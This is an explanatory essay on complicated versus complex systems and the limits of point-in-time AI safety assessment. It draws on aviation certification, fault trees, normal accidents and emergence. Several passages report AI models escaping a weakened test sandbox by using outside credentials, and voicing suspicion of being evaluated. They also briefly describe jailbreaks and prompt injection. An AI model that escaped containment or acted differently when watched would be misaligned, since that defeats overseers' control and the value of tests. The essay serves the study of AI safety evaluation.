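# Complicated, complex and unbounded systems, and what they mean for assessing AI safety

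## Systems, boundaries and what a safety assessment claims

Safety assessment means using evidence to judge whether something people build or operate will cause more harm than they are prepared to accept. Engineers have long assessed aircraft and nuclear plants by analysing the parts of a design, testing the whole, and approving it for stated conditions. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now publish assessments of their own products in much the same vocabulary. How well the method carries over depends on the kind of thing being assessed, as two products from the autumn of 2026 illustrate.

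On 20 October 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX 10, an airliner Boeing had introduced in 2017, by issuing an amended type certificate. According to Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026), the certificate confirms that the aircraft complies with all applicable design and safety requirements. Boeing reported almost 1,000 test flights, with over 2,000 hours in the air, and another 1,000 hours of tests on the ground (AVweb, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). The assessors also knew a good deal about the conditions in which the aircraft would fly. Trained pilots will fly passengers between airports, in kinds of weather that meteorologists can describe.

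Twenty days later the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, a large language model, which is a network trained on text that answers requests in ordinary language and writes software. The previous version was ten weeks old. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the model is available to all users and lists some of what testers had done with it, including software migrations, the design of three electronic devices and work on two open problems in black hole physics. Nobody had to declare in advance which of these the product was for. Such products can also reach very large audiences. When OpenAI, a rival developer, brought GPT-6 to its chatbot ChatGPT in October, the release reached all 1.2 billion users, according to GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*.

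Both products went through extensive tests. What did the tests establish, and how long do the results hold? A type certificate supports years of flights by aircraft built after the FAA signed it. It is much less clear whether a single judgement about a general-purpose AI model can justify relying on the model in the same way, or what should replace that judgement if it can't.

Certification doesn't settle an aircraft's safety for good either. The FAA had also certified the smaller MAX 8, and two crashes of that model killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA is still ordering changes, and AVweb reports that airlines must fit further protections to existing MAX aircraft by October 2029. The contrast between aircraft and AI therefore has more to do with how much of the future assessors can describe in advance than with whether their assessment is final.

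### Systems, environments and boundaries

A system is a set of components that act on one another and together do something. A component is a part that one can describe separately, such as a sensor, a wing or a program. The environment is everything outside the system that affects it or is affected by it. An autopilot's environment includes the rest of the aeroplane, the weather, the crew, and the sensors, including the ways they can fail.

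The system boundary separates what is being assessed from its environment. The analyst chooses where to draw it, and Engineering X's *Concepts and definitions in Systems* explains that it may shift with the problem in hand. For example, an analyst can leave the pilots outside the boundary when asking whether an autopilot holds its altitude, but has to include them when asking why crews keep misreading the autopilot.

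A badly placed boundary can hide the source of an accident. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on the assurance of safety-critical software, name this as a cause of failure. They warn against examining only the equipment, or in AI only the algorithm, and leaving out the people and organisations that deliver the service. They point to the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, when a faulty update to a security product disabled computers around the world. An assessor who had drawn the boundary around the program and left out its update channel would have missed the danger.

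### Hazard, risk and "safe"

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions of its environment. One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples is an uncommanded pitch down, in which an aircraft's nose drops without an order from the pilots. The crew may have time to recover if this happens at cruising height, but may not if it happens shortly after take-off. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and a system is safe when its risk stays at or below a level that people have decided to tolerate.

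A claim that something is safe is therefore incomplete unless it states the use, the environment and the tolerated level of risk. A bread knife is safe for slicing bread in an adult's kitchen but unsafe in a nursery. Likewise, Bloomfield and Rushby note that the FAA certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but never software by itself. It approves a program only for its role in a particular function of a particular aeroplane.

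The tolerated level is the part people most often leave out. In aviation, the worst failures must be "not anticipated to occur in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type". AI developers mostly describe the level with adjectives. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with what the developer intends) from "very low" to "low". The stated reason was greater uncertainty after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The revision is candid, but a reader cannot convert either adjective into a rate of harm or tell how far apart the two are.

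"Safety" also has a narrower meaning in engineering than in AI. Bloomfield and Rushby use "safety" for the harm a system may do to its environment, and "security" for the harm the environment may do to the system. AI developers tend to call both "safety", with some justification. When a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon, the attack on the system also puts other people at risk.

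### The form of a safety claim

The basic claim of a safety assessment is that a version v has a property P under conditions c, or P(v, c) for short. Evidence for P(v, c) supports a claim about a new version v′, or new conditions c′, only if somebody can also argue that the difference does not matter much. Engineers routinely make such arguments. For example, the MAX 10 received an amended certificate because the FAA treats it as a derivative of earlier 737s.

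A test that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.2, the restricted twin of Fable 5.2, shows how much the result depends on v and c. The company placed the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it, and set more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was almost seven times as high for Mythos 5.1, at 21%, and Mythos 5 reached 39%. The 3.1% rate applies to that sandbox and those scenarios, and is not an estimate of how often the model would break out of a customer's network.

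Gaps can open in c even when every measurement is sound:

- Test conditions may differ from those of use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent (an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser), which the company ran without the extra safeguards of the live product. That probably makes the results pessimistic, but they describe a system that no customer uses.
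- The test itself can become a condition. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

Capability claims have the same form. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that its model GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access", and the claim would be different without that condition.

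WBJB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) separates several claims involved in approving an airliner. The FAA has found that the design meets the standards, Boeing must go on showing that it can build to that design, and each finished aircraft then needs its own clearance. The distinction matters in practice. After a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in mid-air in 2024, scrutiny fell on Boeing's manufacturing. Manufacturing hardly matters for an AI model, because every copy of a trained network is identical, but the things customers connect to it vary.

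Three terms build on this form. A *point-in-time assessment* is a safety judgement made once, on one version under stated conditions, that others rely on afterwards. A car's annual roadworthiness test is one example. AI systems usually get this kind of assessment just before release, although Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Foresight Review on the Safe Adoption of AI* observes that few are truly finished at that point.

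An *operational design domain* is a written statement of c: the places, weather, tasks and users for which makers intend a system and assessors have examined it. The term is common in automated driving, where a driverless taxi's domain might be certain streets, below a certain speed, without snow. Nuclear engineers similarly limit pressure, temperature and flow to keep a reactor within conditions they know to be safe, without having to follow every detail of its core.

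A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes close to one. Its argument about misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Unlike a classical safety case, it covers many uses rather than one.

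### The model and the system around it

In discussions of AI, c is easy to overlook because people say "the model" when they mean something larger. The AI model is the trained network, in effect a very large file of numbers. The AI system is the model together with its instructions, tools, safeguards, users and surroundings. Some definitions are narrower. The glossary in *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026) lists data, algorithms or models, and computing infrastructure. The wider definition is more useful for assessing safety because whether a hazard causes harm depends largely on the users and surroundings.

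Anthropic builds two systems, Fable and Mythos, on the same model. Fable is for the general public and has classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. An older model answers the blocked requests, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A member of the public who asks Fable 5.2 how to break into a test server therefore gets an answer from a different network. Mythos is for vetted organisations and has looser safeguards. The question "Is the model safe?" has no single answer here, because the two systems give different people access to the same network with different limits.

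The close parallel with aviation software explains a difficulty that Bloomfield and Rushby raise about general-purpose models. Developers intend these models as components for a wide range of applications, so they typically don't know the environment when they assess a model. Whoever builds the application then has to describe the environment and find the hazards in it. A bank that adds a chatbot to its website may have far less expertise in this than the company that trained the model.

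### What developers test before a release

Large AI developers publish their pre-release test results in a document called a system card. Despite the name, much of the testing is of the model, and most of the tests fall into three groups.

Capability tests measure what a model could do on its own or for someone who wanted to misuse it. Anthropic asks, for instance, whether a model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and whether it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It judged that Opus 5.5 crossed the first threshold but not the second. In Anthropic's cybersecurity testing, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. A model that crosses a threshold generally needs stronger safeguards before release.

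Other testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, which is called red teaming. They write jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's training to refuse, and use prompt injection, planting hostile instructions in web pages or files that an agent will read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes one test with bait placed among difficult hacking problems and another, under the heading of deceptive interactions with users, with a broken search tool.

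Tests of safeguards check whether the filters stop what they should and how often they block harmless requests. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5.5, and accepts that its classifiers will block too much for a while. Developers may also change a product in response to results. OpenAI adjusted what GPT-6.2 refuses after the model became less resistant to jailbreaks, according to system card passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

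Outside organisations do part of this work. The UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation organisation METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before release.

Bloomfield and Rushby harshly criticised such programmes in 2024. They said the company and government frameworks they examined relied on weak methods such as red teaming, and reduced risk by adjusting the model in doubt, which they likened to a fox guarding the henhouse. Part of that criticism is now out of date. Fable's classifiers are separate from the model they guard, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on threat modelling, which means setting out who or what could cause harm and how. Their complaint about the environment has held up better. OpenAI did try to forecast Astra's misbehaviour by simulating traffic from its own internal use of Codex, its coding agent, but that traffic represents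 only one workplace, which the company can observe.

### Three kinds of system

The value of a point-in-time assessment depends on the system inside the boundary. A *complicated* system, such as a mechanical watch, has many parts, but an expert can work out its overall behaviour from the parts and how they were designed to connect. In a *complex* system, such as city traffic, the overall behaviour depends on how the parts interact and adapt, so studying each car separately does not predict a traffic jam. An *unbounded* system, such as e-mail, has participants, uses or surroundings that nobody can fully list, and nobody sees or controls all of it.

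Whether a system is complicated or complex often depends on where its boundary is drawn. The MAX 10 on the factory floor is a complicated machine, but the air traffic it will join next year is a complex system. Engineering X points out that even a large system has low complexity if it consists of many similar, predictable parts.

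## Complicated and complex systems

Weaver (1948), in *Science and Complexity*, asked which problems science could solve with its existing methods, and made the same point about size with a billiard table. A nineteenth-century physicist could predict the path of one ball and, with much more work, the paths of two or three. With ten or fifteen balls, there is too much to calculate. With millions, some questions become easy again. Nobody can follow a particular ball, but a statistician can work out how many balls will hit a stretch of cushion each second, on average.

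Weaver called this disorganised complexity. Life insurers depend on it, since they can't tell when any one customer will die but can predict quite accurately how many will die in a year. Safety assessors do something similar when they use a failure rate. The maker of a million identical valves can estimate how many will stick next year without knowing which. Such averages hold only while the individual events are largely independent. Weaver pointed out that if somebody lined the balls up and set them rolling side by side, they would never collide and the statistical methods would no longer apply.

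Weaver used the term "organised complexity" for problems that fall between the few balls and the millions. They involve a moderate number of factors that depend on one another so closely that neither the equations for a few variables nor the averages for millions can solve them. His examples include ageing, the price of wheat and the behaviour of a labour union. He used "complex" and "complicated" for the same problems. He thought science had to learn to handle organised complexity over the next 50 years, and he saw promise in electronic computers and in mixed teams like those that had planned anti-submarine warfare.

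### Recipes, rockets and rainforests

The distinction between complicated and complex systems owes much to health policy. In *Complicated and Complex Systems*, a discussion paper for a Canadian commission on health care, Glouberman and Zimmerman (2002) compared following a recipe, sending a rocket to the moon and raising a child. They classed following a recipe as a simple problem because it produces much the same cake every time. Sending a rocket to the moon is complicated because it requires formulae and many kinds of expert, but rockets are alike in critical ways, so one success makes the next more likely. Raising a child is complex because success with one child doesn't guarantee success with the next, and expertise can help but is neither necessary nor sufficient.

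The rocket is a less clear-cut example than it seems, because a successful launch is good evidence about the next one only if somebody understands why it succeeded. In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home from the programme's 113th flight, after insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles before, and investigators found that managers had grown used to it because those flights had returned safely.

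Glouberman and Zimmerman were mainly interested in reform. They complained that health experts acknowledge the complexity of health care and then plan as if it were merely complicated. Their most striking case is Brazil, where the World Bank forecast 1.2 million cases of HIV/AIDS by 2000 and the actual number was about 0.5 million. They credit Brazil's refusal to accept the usual assumptions, such as that a poor country can't afford treatment or that illiterate patients can't follow a drug regime. The gap shows that the forecast was badly wrong, but it is much weaker evidence that thinking in terms of complexity reduced the number of cases, because a single country provides no comparison to isolate the cause.

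The third source is a management tool called Cynefin (a Welsh word, pronounced kuh-NEV-in), which Dave Snowden began to develop at IBM in 1999. Snowden and Boone (2007), in *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making*, use it to sort the issues that leaders face by the relation between cause and effect:

- In a simple context everyone can see the relation, and the leader applies an established rule.
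- In a complicated context the relation is clear to an expert but not to everyone, so the leader has to have it analysed. A motorist hears the engine knocking and takes the car to a mechanic.
- In a complex context people understand why things happened only afterwards. The leader should try small experiments that can fail safely, and watch for patterns.
- In a chaotic context the relation keeps shifting, and the leader has to act at once to restore some order.

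A fifth context, disorder, is for leaders who can't tell which of the others they are in.

Snowden and Boone illustrate the difference between complicated and complex systems with a Ferrari and the Brazilian rainforest. An expert mechanic can take the car apart and put it back together unchanged, while the rainforest changes constantly as species die out or a farm diverts a stream. Kurtz and Snowden, in *The new dynamics of strategy*, called Cynefin a "sense-making device", and an early version labelled the complicated context "knowable". The framework does not classify objects, although the example makes it sound as if it does.

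Glouberman and Zimmerman's standard example of a complicated problem is sending a rocket to the moon. Snowden and Boone use the Apollo 13 emergency, in which engineers had to improvise a repair from whatever the astronauts had on board, as an example of a complex situation. The two classifications are compatible because the spacecraft was a well-understood machine, but the people on the ground were in a situation that no procedure covered.

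A safety assessor can't use Cynefin's labels as they stand, because the same system could change category when someone with more expertise assessed it. Safety engineers therefore tend to base the labels on the system itself. Judge, Elahi and colleagues explain in *Beyond the limits of knowledge* that cause and effect in a complicated system are stable enough for an analyst to break a problem into pieces, study each piece and reassemble the results. They list fault tree analysis among the established methods for doing this.

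### A fault tree for a pair of brakes

Suppose a car has two brake channels, either of which can stop it. The assessor starts with the event to be avoided, losing all braking during an hour's drive, and works backwards through its possible causes. The resulting diagram is a fault tree, whose branches meet at gates. An OR gate means any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means all of them have to occur. Loss of all braking sits above an AND gate because both channels have to fail.

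Each channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both in the same hour is the product:

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

Now suppose that 5% of failures strike both channels together. Contaminated brake fluid might do this, or a mechanic who makes the same mistake twice. The tree needs an OR gate at the top, with the shared cause as a second branch:

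0.05 × 1/10,000 = 5 in a million

The original branch, which now covers only the 95% of failures that remain independent, contributes less than 1 in 100 million and hardly affects the total. The car is therefore about 500 times as likely to lose its brakes as first calculated, although each channel is as reliable as before.

The natural remedies are to add another channel or to use better ones. The table gives the chance of losing all braking in an hour with each remedy, assuming that a shared cause makes every channel in the car fail.

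| Design | All failures independent | 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels | 1 in 100 million | about 5 in a million |
| Three channels | 1 in a trillion | about 5 in a million |
| Two channels, each ten times as reliable | 1 in 10 billion | about 5 in 10 million |

A third channel would add almost no safety here. Making each channel ten times as reliable would make the pair only about ten times as safe, whereas it would make the pair a hundred times as safe if the channels failed independently. In the original pair, shared causes would contribute more to the risk than independent failures unless they accounted for fewer than 1 in 10,000 failures. The final figure therefore depends almost entirely on the 5%, the number assessors know least about, because shared failures are rare and seldom turn up in tests of a single component.

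The calculation also assumes that somebody notices when one channel has failed. If the channels are inspected every 100 hours and a failure can go unnoticed until then, each channel has about a 1 in 100 chance of failing between inspections. The chance that both fail is about 1 in 10,000, or an average of 1 in a million per hour. The brakes are then a hundred times more likely to fail than in the first calculation, even if the channels have no shared cause of failure.

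A fault tree gives a trustworthy answer only under these conditions:

- The assessor knows the parts. A component missing from the tree adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it is.
- The assessor knows how the parts affect one another. If one brake channel heats the other when it fails, the tree needs a branch for that.
- Failures are independent, or the assessor knows how far they are not.
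- The surroundings stay as they were when somebody measured the failure rates. A rate from dry roads in Spain is a poor guide to a winter on salted roads in Norway.

### The dependability perspective

Meeting those conditions takes far more work than drawing the tree. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers try to meet them for flight controls, nuclear shutdown systems and other equipment whose failure could kill people. The central requirement of this dependability perspective is "near-complete understanding" of the system. Its engineers must know how it works, what hazards it brings and how the design removes or reduces them, and they must be able to justify their confidence that they have done all this correctly.

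Designers begin by searching for hazards, and they repeat the search after each remedy because the remedy can introduce new ones. If fire is a hazard, they first try to remove fuel and sources of ignition. If they can't, they add a system to put fires out, and then have to consider what happens when that system fails. They also keep the parts that prevent harm small and separate from the rest, a practice called partitioning, so that as little of the system as possible needs the closest scrutiny. For example, an aircraft's entertainment screens should be unable to disturb its flight controls.

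This process yields a list of requirements, and assessors check that a system that met them would be safe in its expected environment. They then check that the detailed specification captures the requirements, that the finished system matches the specification, and that anything in the system that nobody asked for is harmless, a property called innocuity. This last check is important for software, because a programmer who needs only a few trigonometric functions will usually install a whole library to get them.

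It is hard to show that a system is safe by testing alone because of the number of tests required. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that all the aircraft of one modern type make between 100 million and 1 billion flights. If a flight lasts about 90 minutes, the catastrophic failure rate must be no higher than about 1 in a billion per hour for no such failure to be expected across all those flights.

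Testing alone can't establish anything close to that. If an assessor knows nothing else about a system and considers every failure rate equally plausible beforehand, then after t hours without failure, the chance of another s hours without failure is t/(t + s), or one half when s equals t. Boeing's 2,000 hours of test flights with the MAX 10 would by themselves justify even odds of another 2,000 hours without failure. A busy airliner flies that many hours in less than a year. To reach even odds for a billion hours, Boeing would have to fly one aircraft continuously for about 115,000 years, or 1,000 aircraft for more than a century.

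Tests justify more confidence when assessors understand the system. Bloomfield and Rushby cite statistical work showing that if analysis leaves assessors 95% confident that a system has no dangerous faults, n hours without failure support a forecast of roughly 10n more. An aircraft manufacturer also doesn't need confidence for the fleet's whole lifetime on the first day. Few aircraft are flying in the first year, so confidence for perhaps 100,000 hours is enough, and 10,000 hours of tests without failure can provide it. The first year's record then supports confidence in the second year, and so on.

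This is a persuasive account of how aviation reached failure rates that nobody could have measured in advance. But it depends heavily on the 95% figure, which comes from understanding the design, and it assumes that next year's flights will be much like last year's. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that hazard analysis is inexact and that stating assumptions about the environment is often the most error-prone part of the work. They consider near-complete understanding infeasible for components that learn from data.

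### What makes a system complex

In *Safer Complex Systems*, McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021) call a system complex only if even somebody who knows both its parts and their interactions can't predict everything it does. Such unpredictable behaviour is called emergent. Four properties commonly produce it.

The first is nonlinearity, which means that effects are out of proportion to their causes. A hundred extra cars on a motorway at three in the morning make no difference, but at eight they may bring it to a standstill.

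Feedback occurs when an effect acts back on its own cause. Glouberman and Zimmerman describe a vicious circle of this kind in hospitals. When an emergency room is overcrowded, the authorities make the reasonable decision to give it more money, which they take from less urgent services. People who would have used those services get worse and go to the emergency room, which becomes more crowded and needs still more money.

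In an adaptive system, the parts change their behaviour in response to what happens. Drivers slow down for a speed camera and accelerate after passing it, so the speeds it records are a poor guide to speeds on the rest of the road.

Interdependence means parts rely on one another, often in ways their owners haven't noticed. Judge and colleagues recount how a lightning strike in August 2019 led to a power cut that affected more than a million users in England and disrupted railways, hospitals, water supplies and airports. Two large power stations shut down, but the combined output lost from many small generators may have been greater. Small generators had multiplied over the previous decade, but the network's software and operating rules dated from a time when most electricity came from a few large plants.

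A system is complex when these properties combine so that its behaviour cannot be predicted from its parts. No single property is enough. A fuse is nonlinear, since it does nothing until the current reaches a limit and then cuts it off completely, and a thermostat works by feedback, but both are easy to understand. The table that Judge and colleagues offer for telling complicated systems from complex ones is too strict. In it, complicated systems have proportionate effects and stop entirely when a key part breaks. By that standard, an airliner that can land safely after losing an engine would not be complicated.

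A system can also be complex without having many parts. McDermid and colleagues give the example of the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It uses a grid of squares, each either alive or dead. At every step, a living square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. These are the only rules, yet some starting patterns of half a dozen living squares die out almost at once, while others of the same size grow and shift for hundreds of steps. A player usually can't tell which will happen by inspecting the squares.

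Planners who treat a complex system as complicated can go wrong even when their arithmetic is correct. A commission in Ontario calculated the savings from restructuring hospitals in nine steps, from net expenses to the cost of the new system, and took the result of each step as given in the next. Glouberman and Zimmerman attribute the failure of the predicted savings partly to this procedure, which did not account for feedback and let errors multiply from step to step. A fault tree with a missing branch has the same weakness, because it also leaves out part of how the system can behave.

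### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow went further and argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in some technologies. His argument rests on two ideas. Interactive complexity means that failures can combine in sequences that nobody planned or expected, and that operators can't see or can't immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a process has little slack. One step follows quickly from another, there is only one way to do things, and nobody can pause to think.

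Perrow thought that tight coupling and unexpected interactions were each manageable without the other. A dam is tightly coupled, but it fails in familiar ways. A university has many unexpected interactions, but people can usually fix a problem in one department before it stops the others from working. Nuclear plants have both properties. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because he thought they were inherent, though he accepted that they might be very rare.

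His main example was Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of its second reactor stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed, but the core kept producing heat. Emergency pumps started, but no water reached the steam generators because a valve in each of the two supply lines was shut. Workers had probably left both valves closed after a test two days earlier, and a maintenance tag hid one of the warning lights.

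Meanwhile, a relief valve had opened to release pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room suggested it had closed, but the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. Instruments showed a high water level in one vessel, so the operators concluded the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but little radiation escaped.

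The closed valves in the two supply lines are a real case of the brake example, since a single maintenance job had probably disabled both lines. Perrow's argument doesn't depend on that, though. He stressed that each failure was small and that the operators acted sensibly given what they could see. He also thought the usual remedies could backfire. Extra safety devices add parts that can interact. Operators on the spot need freedom to improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but tight coupling requires them to follow strict central procedures. Perrow doubted that one organisation could do both, and concluded that societies should abandon nuclear power.

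A group of researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, started from the opposite observation, that some organisations run dangerous technology for years with remarkably few accidents. To find out how, they studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Their work became known as high reliability theory.

On the carriers, they found that orders followed rank in quiet periods, but when aircraft were landing every minute or so, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even the most junior sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick, who worked with Roberts, offered an answer to Perrow's dilemma. He argued that if long training gives everyone the same assumptions, people can improvise separately and still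 act together, so an organisation can have central discipline and local freedom at once.

This is a good answer to the claim that no organisation can combine the two, but a weaker one to the claim that accidents are inevitable. The researchers chose their cases for their good records, and a good record is consistent with a low accident rate as well as a rate of zero. The political scientist Scott Sagan expected high reliability theory to explain the absence of an accidental nuclear war when he examined the handling of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Instead, he found a long list of close calls in the archives, and his conclusions were closer to Perrow's. The Berkeley cases also may not have been as tightly coupled as a reactor. Air traffic controllers, for example, have some slack because they can keep aircraft on the ground when the sky is full.

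Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has investigated many industrial disasters, criticised Perrow's theory in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999). One of his main objections was that Perrow gave no way to measure either of his properties and placed technologies on his chart by judgement, which makes it hard to settle whether air traffic control, for example, is tightly coupled. If a critic points to a safe system with both properties, a defender of the theory can always reply that its coupling is looser than it seems. Hopkins also thought that the theory covered very few accidents, since most of the disasters people attribute to complexity turn out to involve warnings that managers ignored.

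He later argued that even Three Mile Island was not a normal accident. In September 1977, a relief valve of the same kind had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there also misread the water level and cut back the emergency supply. The plant survived because they discovered the open valve in about 20 minutes and the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote memos urging new instructions for operators, but the instructions never reached Three Mile Island.

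Hopkins's argument about this accident is stronger than Perrow's, because the same sequence of events had already happened once and somebody had understood it. However, the important memo is easier to pick out afterwards than among all the others a manager receives. Perrow's terms still help an assessor ask useful questions about a design, such as how long operators have between a failure and harm, and whether their instruments show the state of the plant or only the commands sent to it. Designers can act on the answers without first deciding whether the whole plant is complex.

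### Does "complex" just mean "not yet understood"?

The Davis-Besse memos suggest a broader objection. If the right memo would have made the accident at Three Mile Island comprehensible, perhaps systems are called "complex" only because assessors haven't yet learned enough about them.

In November 1940, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted apart in a wind that it should easily have withstood. The deck's movement altered the flow of air around it, which made the deck move further. Nobody had designed that feedback, and the bridge's engineers did not foresee what it could do. Designers of long bridges now routinely test for it in wind tunnels. This gives some support to Weaver's view of organised complexity as work that science had yet to do.

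Many systems engineers accept part of the objection. In *Safer Complex Systems*, a presentation to the International Council on Systems Engineering, Kemp and Gerardo (2024) observe that some people think their system is complex when it is not. They recommend better modelling and analysis to "make the (subjectively) complex complicated", and a separate approach for genuinely complex systems. They also call for tools to distinguish genuinely complex systems from highly complicated ones, which implies that engineers don't yet have a reliable test. They assert that both kinds exist but don't argue for it.

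Complete knowledge of a system's rules can still leave important questions about it open. The Game of Life has no hidden parts, and anyone can apply its rules step by step to see what happens. But mathematicians have proved that, on an unlimited grid, no general procedure can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. Someone who wants to know may have to run the game and wait, perhaps for ever. A trained neural network raises a related problem, since its developers can read every number in it and still not know what it will do.

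Gaining more knowledge of a system can also take steeply increasing effort. Suppose that small errors in a weather forecast double every day. To make an equally good forecast one day further ahead, meteorologists have to halve the error in their measurements. To make one ten days further ahead, they have to reduce the error about a thousandfold. Better instruments help, and forecasts have improved a great deal, but each additional day takes more effort than the one before.

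People are harder still, because they respond to what others find out about them. If a traffic authority announces that a road will be congested on Friday, some drivers take another route and the forecast turns out wrong. The authority can try to adjust its forecasts for this reaction, but drivers may learn to anticipate the adjustment.

So the objection is right about some systems and wrong about others, and it can be right about one question and wrong about another for the same system. For example, London will probably be warmer in July than in January, but nobody can forecast whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. Judge and colleagues add that a system can change from one kind to the other as its circumstances change or as people learn more. It is therefore safer to ask whether someone can work out each claim from the system's parts than to give the whole system one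 label.

An assessor who wrongly calls a system complex may abandon analysis that would have worked, and Kemp and Gerardo warn against pressure to remove regulations on the grounds that everything has become too complex. The opposite mistake, treating a complex system as complicated, is harder to notice because a fault tree still produces a figure such as 1 in 100 million, and nobody can tell from the figure that a branch is missing.

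## How unsafe behaviour emerges from parts that work

A fault tree can mislead even when it includes every component, because a system can behave dangerously while every part works as designed. Engineers call such behaviour emergent. Philosophers use the word for two quite different ideas, one of which is much stranger than safety assessment requires.

### Weak and strong emergence

Emergent properties are properties of a whole that none of its parts has alone. This definition covers almost everything. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, points out that even filing cabinets and packs of cards have such properties. For example, a pack can be in order, which a single card can't. An assessor is concerned with how hard it is to work out the property of the whole from what is known about the parts.

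*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) calls a feature of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules governing the parts and from outside conditions, but "only by simulation", which means working through the system's history step by step. Two five-square patterns in the Game of Life show when simulation is needed. The glider returns to its original shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal, so after four million steps it will be a million squares away if nothing gets in its path. The R pentomino spreads in all directions, leaving debris and throwing off gliders. Nobody found a shortcut for telling whether it would grow for ever, so people ran it and found that it settled down after 1,103 steps.

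For Bedau, the need to simulate does not come from human ignorance, since even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to simulate the R pentomino, only faster. Chalmers defines weak emergence more loosely, as a high-level fact that is unexpected given the low-level rules. The glider counts as weakly emergent for him, since few people would expect it from reading the rules, but its flight does not meet Bedau's stricter test. The difference is useful in safety work. Some behaviour is unpredicted only because nobody did an analysis that was available, and more careful thought can deal with it. Trials and monitoring are needed for unpredictable behaviour, which no analysis would have revealed without running the system.

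Chalmers calls a property strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from all the facts about the parts. Explaining such a property would require new fundamental laws of physics. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Bedau finds the idea "uncomfortably like magic" and complains that philosophers who defend its scientific usefulness keep citing the same few papers, most of which were about 25 years old when he wrote.

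The safety argument needs only weak emergence, which means that people can learn how a system behaves only by running it. An assessor who has studied each part separately has therefore not yet learned how the whole system behaves. Engineers sometimes claim more than this. *An Initial Framework Assessing the Safety of Complex Systems* (McDermid, Garnett and colleagues, 2021) rules out prediction from parts and interactions alone. Taken literally, that is close to strong emergence, and it would make simulation nearly useless, since a simulator contains little besides parts and interactions. A more modest claim by the economist Herbert Simon is enough to show that component tests are insufficient. He wrote in 1962 that inferring the properties of the whole from those of the parts is "not a trivial matter", as quoted in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen,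 2025).

The simulation in Bedau's definition also needs the outside conditions as input, which is a problem for open systems. In the Game of Life these conditions are the starting pattern, but in an open system they include everything that enters while the system runs. A chatbot's developer can test any conversation it likes, but it doesn't know what messages users will send next year. Even a perfect simulator would predict the chatbot's behaviour only for the messages somebody thought to put in.

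However, an assessor rarely needs an exact prediction. *Setting the Demons Loose*, a philosophical paper on processes whose outcomes nobody can work out by a shortcut, argues that such processes rule out only the most precise predictions. A hospital that uses a chatbot needs a good estimate of how often the chatbot will recommend a lethal dose, and that rate may be quite stable even if individual answers are not.

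### A new road that slows everyone down

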